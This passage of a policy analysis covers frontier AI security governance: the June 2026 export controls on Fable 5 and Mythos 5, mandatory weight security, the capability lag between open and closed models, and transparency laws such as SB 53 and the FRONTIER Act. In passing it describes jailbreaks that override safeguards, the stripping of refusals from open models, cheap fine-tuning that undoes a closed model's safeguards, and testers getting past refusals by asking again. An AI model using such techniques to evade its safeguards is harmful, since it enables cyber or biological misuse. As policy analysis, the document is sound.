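Five months before that rescission, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to two hosted models. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes it as essentially the company's more restricted Mythos model with safeguards added for public use. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national", including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees.

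RUSI reports that the letter cited technologies essential to national security and that the dispute concerned a possible jailbreak that adversaries could exploit. According to HSF Kramer, officials had seen reports that users could override Fable's safeguards and use the model to create cyber threats. The officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones, so it disabled the models for everyone.

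On 26 June, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a limited group of vetted users. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had chosen to work with officials instead of challenging them in court. During the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it might collect users' citizenship and nationality. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over the loss of access.

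HSF Kramer says that before the June directive, the government had never used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. The AI Diffusion Rule did not restrict ordinary use of hosted models. US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export, but the rule exempted permanent employees of companies based in the listed countries, so many developers did not need a licence for their foreign staff. The June directive reversed both choices, covering customers and employees without any such exemption.

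The order concerned a jailbreak, not stolen weights, and Anthropic held the models throughout. It was a fast response, and it could work only because Anthropic ran the models itself. But a nationality test fit the problem poorly, because an American could exploit the same jailbreak and a ban on foreign employees could have locked out engineers who could repair it. The worldwide shutdown did stop misuse by Americans, but only because Anthropic could not comply more narrowly. It also took the models away from people using them to find and fix flaws in their own software.

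The process drew as much criticism as the directive itself. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government up to 30 days to review certain models before release, but expressly created no licensing requirement. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the review can be when the government may impose export controls on a model days after its launch. Anthropic had given officials an early look at the model and worked with them to reduce its risks, but still received the directive.

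RUSI points out that the European Commission's powers rest on a published law, while a classified threshold determines which models the American review covers, so outsiders can't see the criteria. It also warns that without a common standard, each developer has to negotiate with the government alone. It expects sudden restrictions to push other countries towards open-weight models, over which the US government would have less control. The June controls were too brief to test this prediction, but a foreign company that suddenly lost an important tool has an obvious reason to prefer one that the US government can't restrict.

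### The case for a mandatory level

The main argument for a legal minimum is Nevo's point that a company bears only part of the harm from a theft. Suppose a $100 million security programme would halve a developer's annual risk of theft, from 10% to 5%. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion, the programme saves it an average of:

0.05 × $1 billion = $50 million a year

The company would lose money on the programme and has a financial reason to reject it. If the stolen model would also cause $5 billion of harm to others, the total saving is:

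0.05 × $6 billion = $300 million a year

The programme is then worth three times as much to society as it costs. These numbers are invented, and no one has good estimates of the real ones. The argument for a law also fails if the company's own loss is large enough. If that loss were $3 billion, the programme would save the company $150 million a year, and the company would pay for it without a law.

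Convergence Analysis thought in 2024 that frontier developers already met the level of security a mandate would require, so a mandate was unlikely to change their behaviour much. The SL5 Task Force's rough estimate that most of them were still finishing SL2 suggests otherwise, though it comes from people who want stronger security. A company that already meets the required level loses little from a mandate apart from the cost of proving compliance.

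Enforcement is a more serious concern. Convergence Analysis points to the EU's data protection law, which requires "appropriate" security but has been enforced inconsistently, partly because regulators lack staff and must judge each organisation separately. It doubts that agencies could evaluate a frontier developer's defences in depth, but accepts that they would have far fewer companies to watch. BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed its 2024 thresholds, and a small team of specialists could examine that many far more closely than a data protection authority can examine every business in its country.

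### Rules that date and audits that leak

A detailed rule can become outdated while it is still legally binding. The AI Diffusion Rule's ban on windows will probably remain sensible for decades, but rules about software or encryption may not. A law written in mid-2024, before confidential computing was ready for production, might have left it out or required it before companies could buy it.

The Code of Practice avoids much of this problem by naming the classes of attacker and letting a company choose equivalent defences. This creates uncertainty, because a company and a regulator can disagree about whether a substitute is good enough. Lawmakers could reduce the uncertainty by defining the class of attacker in law and having a technical agency update the list of accepted defences each year.

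Audit reports, like detailed reports to a government, could help a thief if they leaked. The AI Diffusion Rule offered a partial solution. An accredited private assessor would examine the data centre and certify the result, and the company would make that certification available to BIS, so the government would not need to keep a complete description of the defences. The assessor would still hold sensitive information and would need to protect it about as well as the developer does. A regulator would also have to check some assessments itself, since an assessor who depends on developers for business has a reason to be lenient.

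### Who can afford it?

High fixed costs favour large companies. A security programme costing $50 million a year would take 0.5% of a company's revenue if it earns $10 billion, but 10% if it earns $500 million, the revenue above which California's law counts a developer as large. If the smaller company gave up frontier development, the market would become more concentrated, and the remaining companies would hold more of the models that thieves want.

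A compute threshold exempts most small companies, because few can afford a $125 million training run. The AI Diffusion Rule placed its security conditions on the data centre that stored the weights. If a domestic rule did the same, a small developer above the threshold could rent space in a certified facility, whose owner would spread the cost of guards, shielding and assessments over many customers. The developer would still have to vet its own staff and control their access, and it would depend on the few cloud companies able to run such a facility.

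Governments could also bear part of the cost by testing smaller developers' defences for free and sharing intelligence with them. The sharing has some precedent. In a January 2025 playbook, according to Global Relay, the US cybersecurity agency CISA set out how companies and the government could exchange information about attacks on AI models. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to it. Participation was voluntary, and the change of administration that month left the project's future uncertain.

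Such help makes good security cheaper, but it does not give a company a reason to pay the remaining cost. In the earlier example, a government contribution of $40 million would reduce the company's bill to $60 million, still more than the $50 million it expects to save. A developer could also take a free test, learn that its defences had failed and decide not to repair them. A legal minimum would require the repair, so public help works better alongside a mandate than in place of one.

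Developers also have to be willing to show officials their weaknesses. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access to their models because it is a regulator, and the June directive gave American companies a similar reason for caution. A government could separate its security testers from the officials who can shut down a service, and let the testers report to those officials only the failures that a company refuses to fix. Companies would then have less to fear from an honest test, though officials might learn of a dangerous weakness later.

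## Do the controls help when capable models can be downloaded?

A rule against theft protects only the weights that a developer wants to keep private. If another developer soon publishes an equally capable model, an attacker can wait and download it instead of stealing or training one, and running a copy takes few chips. On this view, securing weights and tracking large clusters only delay catastrophic misuse.

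The hardware figures support this objection. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). At one byte per parameter, its weights would fit on 35 H100s. Five ordinary servers would be enough, and renting them would cost about $72 an hour at the price used earlier. The US rule on remote access starts at 758 H100s, which could hold 18 copies. Smaller models need much less hardware, and those small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year or less, according to an August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

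The value of the controls therefore depends on how long the delay lasts and what defenders can do in that time.

### How long is the delay?

Researchers usually measure the lag by looking backwards from an open model's release. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives the calculation as:

gap = D − T

D is the open model's release date, and T is the date a closed model first scored at least as well. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It matched GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, on an index that combines several tests.

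An open model will not necessarily match today's best closed model in 3.4 months. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index when the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months.

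AISI measured cyber ability directly by giving GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short tasks with five attempts at each, and running them ten times on the 32-step simulated network described earlier. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the network, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, and a model may stall because it is bad at long plans rather than at hacking.

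The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got similar results. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model as equal in cyber ability to a closed model from four months earlier, and equal overall to one from six months earlier.

| Measurement | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
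| CAISI, July 2026 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure is for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. It doesn't show that the gap has widened since July, because Epoch and AISI use different tests. The gap AISI measured had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it found for open models released between January and September 2025.

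Public tests may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month gap into nearly eight months. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored close to GPT-5.5 on a well-known public programming test (75% against 81%) but far below it on one that CAISI had kept private (42% against 78%). The LessWrong post cautions that researchers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions. That can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers.

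Expressing the gap between open and closed models as a single number of months also hides differences in reliability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But it reached only step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In a test of 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, the best closed models gained the ability to run any code in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. A thief who stole the best closed weights that summer would therefore have gained abilities that no downloadable model yet had.

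### Biological ability

AISI warns against applying its cyber result to other abilities, and there seems to be no published measurement of the lag in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered far more sensitive biological questions than the American models did, but it did not test whether the answers were correct. A downloaded model's willingness to answer matters less than its knowledge, because the user can remove its refusals.

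Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's general index, above the 150.0 of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The laboratory trial described earlier found that models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant benefit. Anyone can now download a model that is probably more capable overall than the ones in that trial, so the trial's result is less reassuring about open models than it was. This evidence is indirect, because the index does not measure laboratory help. The scores are also uncertain, and Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3.

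### What can defenders do in a few months?

Suppose that, without good security, someone would steal a dangerous model as soon as it was finished. With good security, attackers have to wait L months for an open model of similar ability. If defenders need T months to prepare, they are exposed for:

T − L months, or not at all if L is longer than T

| Time defenders need | Exposure after an immediate theft | Exposure with a 4-month lag | Exposure with a 7-month lag |
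|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | None | None |
| 6 months | 6 months | 2 months | None |
| 24 months | 24 months | 20 months | 17 months |

A four-month lag fully protects defenders who need three months, but it removes only a sixth of the danger period for those who need two years. This calculation assumes that defenders start work as soon as the closed model exists. If they get access two months later, they have only two months left.

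A theft could also end the lag for everyone, because the thief might publish the weights, as happened with LLaMA. Attackers who could never have broken into the company would then have the model immediately. Weight security therefore helps preserve the lag.

Even a few months can help cyber defenders. Those with access to the best closed model can search their software for flaws and repair them before an open model can find the same ones. AISI calls this period a preparation time. A flaw is no longer a danger once everyone has installed the repair.

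Installing security fixes is the slow part of patching, and attackers can use open models to exploit the delay. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, in effect showing attackers where the flaws were, before users received them in an update. Software makers can respond by shipping updates faster, but hospitals and factories often run old equipment that they can't easily take offline. Papadatos, who heads the AI safety organisation SaferAI, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change tactics in a week.

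Biological defence takes longer. Even with enormous funding, the first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, and most of the world's population waited longer for a dose. Unlike those vaccine developers, defenders preparing for a future attack would not know which virus they were fighting. Companies that make DNA to order could introduce screening more quickly, but a government would have to make every supplier do it, including those abroad. A lag of four to seven months could help officials start such work but would rarely let them finish it.

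An attacker with a downloaded model still has to grow and test a pathogen, and this slow laboratory work gives defenders some extra time. But the extra time helps only if defenders use it, and no one would be monitoring the attacker's copy of the model. The case for keeping a dangerous ability out of open models for years is therefore stronger in biology than in cyber security.

### Restricting open release

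Papadatos wants that kind of restriction and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". A law could require an independent test before a developer publishes a model's weights, and forbid publication if the results exceeded a stated level of danger. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours market competition, proposes a voluntary version in *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. American AI companies would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed independent risk evaluations.

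A release test would have to be right the first time, because no one can recall a published model. It would also have to measure what the model can do after users remove the refusals trained into it, which CAISI left in place when it tested GLM-5.2. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again.

In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged governments not to prohibit open weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the companies accepted that such models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. In a recent example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Hugging Face used open models to investigate because the safeguards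 on closed ones had misclassified its work as an attack.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, and thought the opposite "at least as likely". The Hugging Face case shows that open weights can benefit defenders, but a closed developer could provide much of that benefit by giving vetted defenders a version of its model with fewer safeguards.

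Both sides have money at stake. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most of the letter's backers have business interests in open models. It also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI, which face cheaper Chinese competitors, were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. OpenAI had also signed the letter.

According to the same report, the White House preferred bans on particular Chinese models to a blanket ban. A ban on a particular model could keep it out of American companies and hosting services, but someone planning an attack would ignore the ban and download a copy from abroad. *Where the Weight Lies*, which the legal publication Lawfare published in November 2026, still treated whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented as an open question.

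### Judging only the added risk

Many supporters of open models would judge a release by its marginal risk, which is how much more harm people could do with the model than with tools they already have, such as web search and closed models. Kapoor, Bommasani and co-authors set out this test in 2024. Under it, a model that explains how to make a poison adds little risk if a library book explains it equally well.

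The laboratory trial made this kind of comparison, and its finding for novices favours open release, though not conclusively. The cyber results are less comforting because Kimi K3 can sometimes complete the simulated network attack, which only four models, all closed, had completed in AISI and CAISI's earlier tests.

The answer depends heavily on what each new model is compared with. Suppose each new open model makes an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the previous one did. Each increase looks minor, but after six releases the attacker is 77% more likely to succeed than before the first (1.1⁶ ≈ 1.77). A regulator could avoid this problem by comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available before any capable open model existed. The EU's Code of Practice uses a moving baseline instead, exempting models less capable than one already available for download. That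 suits a rule against theft but would be a poor way to decide what developers may publish next.

Marginal risk is still a better basis for a law than whether a model could help an attacker, because almost any useful model could. But assessing marginal risk requires evidence, and in biology the evidence is thin. Lawmakers have to decide whether a developer must show that the added risk is small before publishing a model, or a government must show that it is large before stopping publication.

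### Governing hardware instead of access

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open models can move the danger elsewhere instead of reducing it. People who lose access may turn to unofficial copies, foreign providers or smuggled chips, where no one can audit what they do. The restrictions would hurt poorer countries most. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions and 30 of those offered the graphics processors used for AI, so for many governments a downloaded model is the only realistic way to run AI independently.

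The paper also points out that closed models have some of the same weaknesses. In one experiment it cites, training a closed OpenAI model on ten harmful examples through the company's own customisation service undermined its safeguards and cost under $0.20. But OpenAI could screen such examples or close the service, and no one can do either once an attacker has a model on their own computer.

Gomes would put the controls in the chips and proposes three rules to start with:

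- A chip would keep a signed record of any training run above a set size.
- The most capable models would run only on approved hardware, with safeguards against unauthorised copies.
- Chips would regularly prove that they were following the rules, and would lose some of their abilities if they missed a check.

There is fairly good evidence that restrictions push ordinary users elsewhere. Gomes cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. This does not show that restrictions help attackers, who would seek out unmonitored systems anyway.

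Existing chips would keep working for years without following the hardware rules, a serious gap that Gomes acknowledges. Gomes compares this slow transition to the Montreal Protocol, which gradually phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. The comparison is weak for catastrophic misuse. Ozone damage depends on total emissions, so covering most new production helps a great deal, but a single group with five old servers could run Kimi K3 even if every new chip followed the rules.

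Chip tracking has the same limit, since many legitimate businesses hold as many chips as that group would need. Detection is even harder because downloadable models are cheap to run. AISI estimated that one full attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models it tested. One set of chips can also handle many requests at once, so even fairly large-scale misuse might not need a noticeable number of chips.

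Many people who use a large open model rent it from a hosting company instead of running it themselves. That company could monitor requests and close accounts much as the developer of a closed model does, which would deter careless users. But a determined attacker could rent only the chips and run the model privately. Ansari treats such private use as a gap in controls on running models.

### Who trains the next open model?

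Tracking could have more effect on the companies that train open models than on the people who download them, but the current rules would miss many of those companies too. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of several leading models:

| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-120b | Open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
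| GPT-5 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) |

All three open models are below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and far below the American one of 10²⁶. On the assumptions used earlier, training Kimi K2.5 would take about 1,700 H100s for 100 days and cost about $7 million in rental fees. A company could train it on 758 H100s in a little over seven months without exceeding the limit in the November rule. Even 10,000 chips, the lowest estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024, would be enough for about six of the 100-day runs at once. These figures leave out failed runs and earlier experiments, which can take much more compute than the final run.

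Chip controls will have more effect on open developers if open models keep growing. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as it has for the largest training runs, a successor to Kimi K2.5 would need almost 10²⁶ FLOP by early 2028. Training it in 100 days would take roughly 27,000 H100s, which are much harder to smuggle or rent unnoticed. At that growth rate, halving a developer's compute would set it back by about six months, which would more than double a four-month lag. This estimate probably overstates the delay, because developers can partly make up for scarce chips with better algorithms or by training on a closed model's outputs. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 despite American export controls.

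Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. The most plausible chokepoint is the supply of chips for very large training runs, because it comes before publication. Controlling that supply still doesn't let a government decide what a company does with a finished model. For example, OpenAI had all the chips it needed when it published gpt-oss-120b.

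China's government has the most influence over whether most of the strongest open models are published. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, takes this to mean that Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them. If Beijing told Chinese companies to keep their most capable models closed, open models would probably fall further behind closed ones quickly, even if American chip rules stayed the same.

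## What can public transparency do instead?

Instead of tracking chips or setting a minimum level of security, a government can require developers to disclose what they know about their models' dangers and what they are doing about them. Laws of this kind usually combine several duties, which could reduce misuse in different ways:

| Duty | What it brings to light | How it could reduce misuse |
|---|---|---|
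| Public disclosure | A developer's safety plan and test results | Outsiders can notice a weak plan or a broken promise |
| Confidential reporting | Risks too sensitive to publish | Officials can prepare defences |
| Incident reporting | A theft, loss of control or actual harm | Officials can investigate and warn others |
| Whistleblower protection | Facts the company left out | Companies find it harder to hide failures |
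| Independent audit | Differences between a company's claims and its practice | The company has to repair weaknesses or explain itself |

Disclosure can also create liability. If the law requires a company to follow its published plan, the state can fine it for failing to do so. The company's own test results could help injured people show in court that it knew about a danger.

### State laws

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report with each new model, describing its intended uses and any restrictions. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety plan, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and report to the state, normally every three months, on catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.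 The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. As enacted, the law counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A thief could therefore hold a dangerous model for months before the developer had to tell the state.

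The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so. The law does not require an independent audit. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, or 0.8% of the cost of the $125 million training run in the earlier example.

New York's RAISE Act follows the Californian model but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has passed a third law, SB 315, which the sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act describe as closely related to the other two. The table compares the Californian and New York laws with that bill as introduced in July 2026:

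| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 | Bill in the House |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million a year | Revenue above $500 million a year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day |

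### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the FRONTIER Act, according to a U.S. House of Representatives record. Each larger class of developer would have its own duties as well as those of the smaller classes:

| Developer | Size | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report incidents |
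| Large | As in the table above | Publish a safety plan, hire a compliance auditor every year, register, and report risks from internal use every three months |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment |

The bill would close the gap in California's definition of an incident. Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. The 72-hour reporting period would start when the developer had good reason to believe the incident had happened. The requirement would not help with a theft the developer never noticed.

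The bill also applies when a developer releases the weights of a closed model. If the release called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, the developer would have to publish a report by the time of release. The developer could still release the weights even if readers found the assessment unconvincing.

Officials could raise the bill's compute threshold but not lower it, even as dangerous capabilities take less compute to train. A dangerous model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be exempt unless Congress changed the law.

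### Auditors and licensed verifiers

*The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that the compliance auditor would check whether a company follows its own safety plan, while the verification organisation would judge whether the plan, if followed, is good enough. A company with a weak plan could pass the audit every year, but it should fail the verification organisation's assessment.

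A verifier would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. The government and the company would receive the report at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. The company would then have 14 days to describe its repairs, and the verifier another seven days to say whether they were adequate. The public would see a redacted version of the report.

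If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one, and could renew the 90-day order with a new finding. Rep. Trahan's office says breaking such an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through this process, which might prevent a repeat of the sudden export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

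To pass verification, a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage is an expected loss of $1 billion, so a model expected to bring $5 billion of benefits could pass. But no one knows the benefits or the risk well, so unless the regulations limited its choices, a verifier could reach almost any result by choosing an optimistic estimate of the benefits or a low probability of disaster.

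Verifiers would also depend on the companies that hire them. To counter this, the bill would require verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, and officials would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected. The verifier could keep its licence if it had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. But people harmed by a model could sue its verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This protection might persuade more firms to enter a new and risky business, but it would also remove one reason for them to be careful.

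The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argues, in an explanation of an earlier draft, that private verifiers can adapt faster than a federal regulator. That is plausible for test methods, which a verifier could change without waiting for a new law. The government would still need considerable expertise, because it could license a verifier only after finding every element of its plan adequate. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* doubts that the new Under Secretary's office could handle the work. That office would have to write the main regulations and set up reporting systems within 180 days. It would also have to license verifiers and review every incident and risk report from developers.

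Independent verification would also start slowly. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August. If the office licensed the first verifier in September, the largest developers would have until September 2028 to hire one.

### The fight over state law

The most disputed part of the bill is its effect on state laws. A June 2026 draft would have imposed a three-year suspension of state laws on how developers build AI models. In response, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the suspension, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful on balance because of its broad override of state laws.

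The July bill narrowed the override to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas. The sponsors say they are targeting laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois, but a court might have to decide whether "new" covers laws that already exist.

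On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline that would make the federal rules a minimum. The bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

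It may be hard to tell which law is more protective. The July bill has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's law, and it requires audits. But a company with $600 million in annual revenue and $900 million in AI spending over three years would count as large under California's law and not under the bill. A company with $200 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending over the same periods would count as large only under the bill. Unless the final text says whether to compare whole laws or individual duties, companies and states could spend years in court over which law is more protective.

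The July bill also lacks whistleblower protection. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the bill dropped this protection, which was in the June draft, but kept a confidential channel through which anyone may report an incident. An employee who tells the government about a stolen model could therefore lose their job for it. California's protection might survive even the July override, because whistleblowing is not one of the three subjects it lists.

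The bill's prospects are uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought Congress might combine the bill with other AI bills for a vote in December. In late November, Trahan had not yet released the full text of her rewrite (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), and on 1 December it still lacked Obernolte's support. Like other pending bills, the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before January 2027.

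### Registering models

A model registry falls between public disclosure and compute reporting. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments keep a confidential database of frontier models. Before releasing a model, a developer would record its size, training compute, data, architecture and hardware, along with its security measures, the results of any dangerous-capability tests and plans for monitoring use. The developer would check or update each entry twice a year.

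The registry would not set safety standards or require a licence. Most of the information would already exist, so developers would mainly have to submit it in a common format. They could reduce the work further by grouping similar models into families and keeping full records only for the most capable ones.

The proposal's most distinctive feature is that businesses would have to check that the frontier models they use are registered. A developer that did not register would lose customers and face a fine based on its turnover. The requirement to check could be effective against a company that wants to sell a model, but it would not affect a company that trains one only for its own use, or a terrorist who downloads or steals one.

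McKernon and colleagues compare a model registry to registries of medical devices, chemicals, nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. The pathogen programme is the closest comparison for biological misuse, but it also has inspections and background checks. Without similar checks, a model registry would depend on developers' honesty. It would also miss the period between training and release, when a developer may already be using a dangerous model internally and others may want to steal it.

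### Does disclosure change what companies do?

Mandatory disclosure of frontier AI risks is too new for anyone to know whether it reduces misuse. The best long-running measure of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what it discloses about how it built a model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. IBM scored 95 in the December 2025 edition, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

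The indicators and the set of companies changed for the 2025 edition, so the fall does not prove that individual companies became more secretive. The scores do show that voluntary disclosure varies greatly and does not steadily improve. But they are a poor guide to catastrophic misuse, because a company with weak security can gain many points by describing its training data or energy use.

SB 53 has already given outsiders a way to accuse a developer of breaking its promises. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by its own published framework for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI said it was complying with the law and that the framework, though ambiguously worded, required those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods.

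The allegation does not prove a violation, but the group would have had much less to compare the release with if the company did not have a published plan that it must follow. The case also shows that vague wording can protect a developer. An independent auditor with access to the company's tests would be better able than a watchdog to resolve such a dispute.

Incident reports could provide better evidence, but the public has seen little of what developers file under SB 53. California's first annual summary is due from January 2027, and it will combine incidents and leave out names. Under the July bill, the first federal summary would be due by January 2028. Neither summary would show how many incidents went undetected, so a rise in reports could mean more danger or just better detection.

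Data breach laws offer some indirect evidence that disclosure can help, though modestly. In the 2000s, most US states began requiring companies to tell people when their data had been stolen. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in 2011 that these laws reduced identity theft from such breaches by about 6% on average. Disclosure may help less after the theft of a model, because no one can cancel the stolen copy the way a person can cancel a card whose details have leaked.

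### Cheap, adaptable and attainable?

Much of the case for transparency is that it costs little. BIS expected its 2024 reporting rule to take each company about 330 hours a year. At an assumed $200 an hour, similar work would cost $66,000, or about 0.05% of the cost of the $125 million training run. Audits and continuing verification would cost far more, but the FRONTIER Act limits them to companies that spend at least $1 billion. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said the bill covers only a handful of companies, not startups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

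Transparency rules can also outlast detailed security rules as the technology changes, because a law that requires a developer to publish its tests does not have to specify which tests to run. Readers can then compare this year's results with last year's.

Transparency rules have broader political support than most AI rules. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside auditing. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed and has since given members of Congress a draft federal bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would require safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and reviews by outside evaluators. The government would need a federal judge's order to block a dangerous model under Anthropic's bill, whereas the FRONTIER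 Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue the order. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws.

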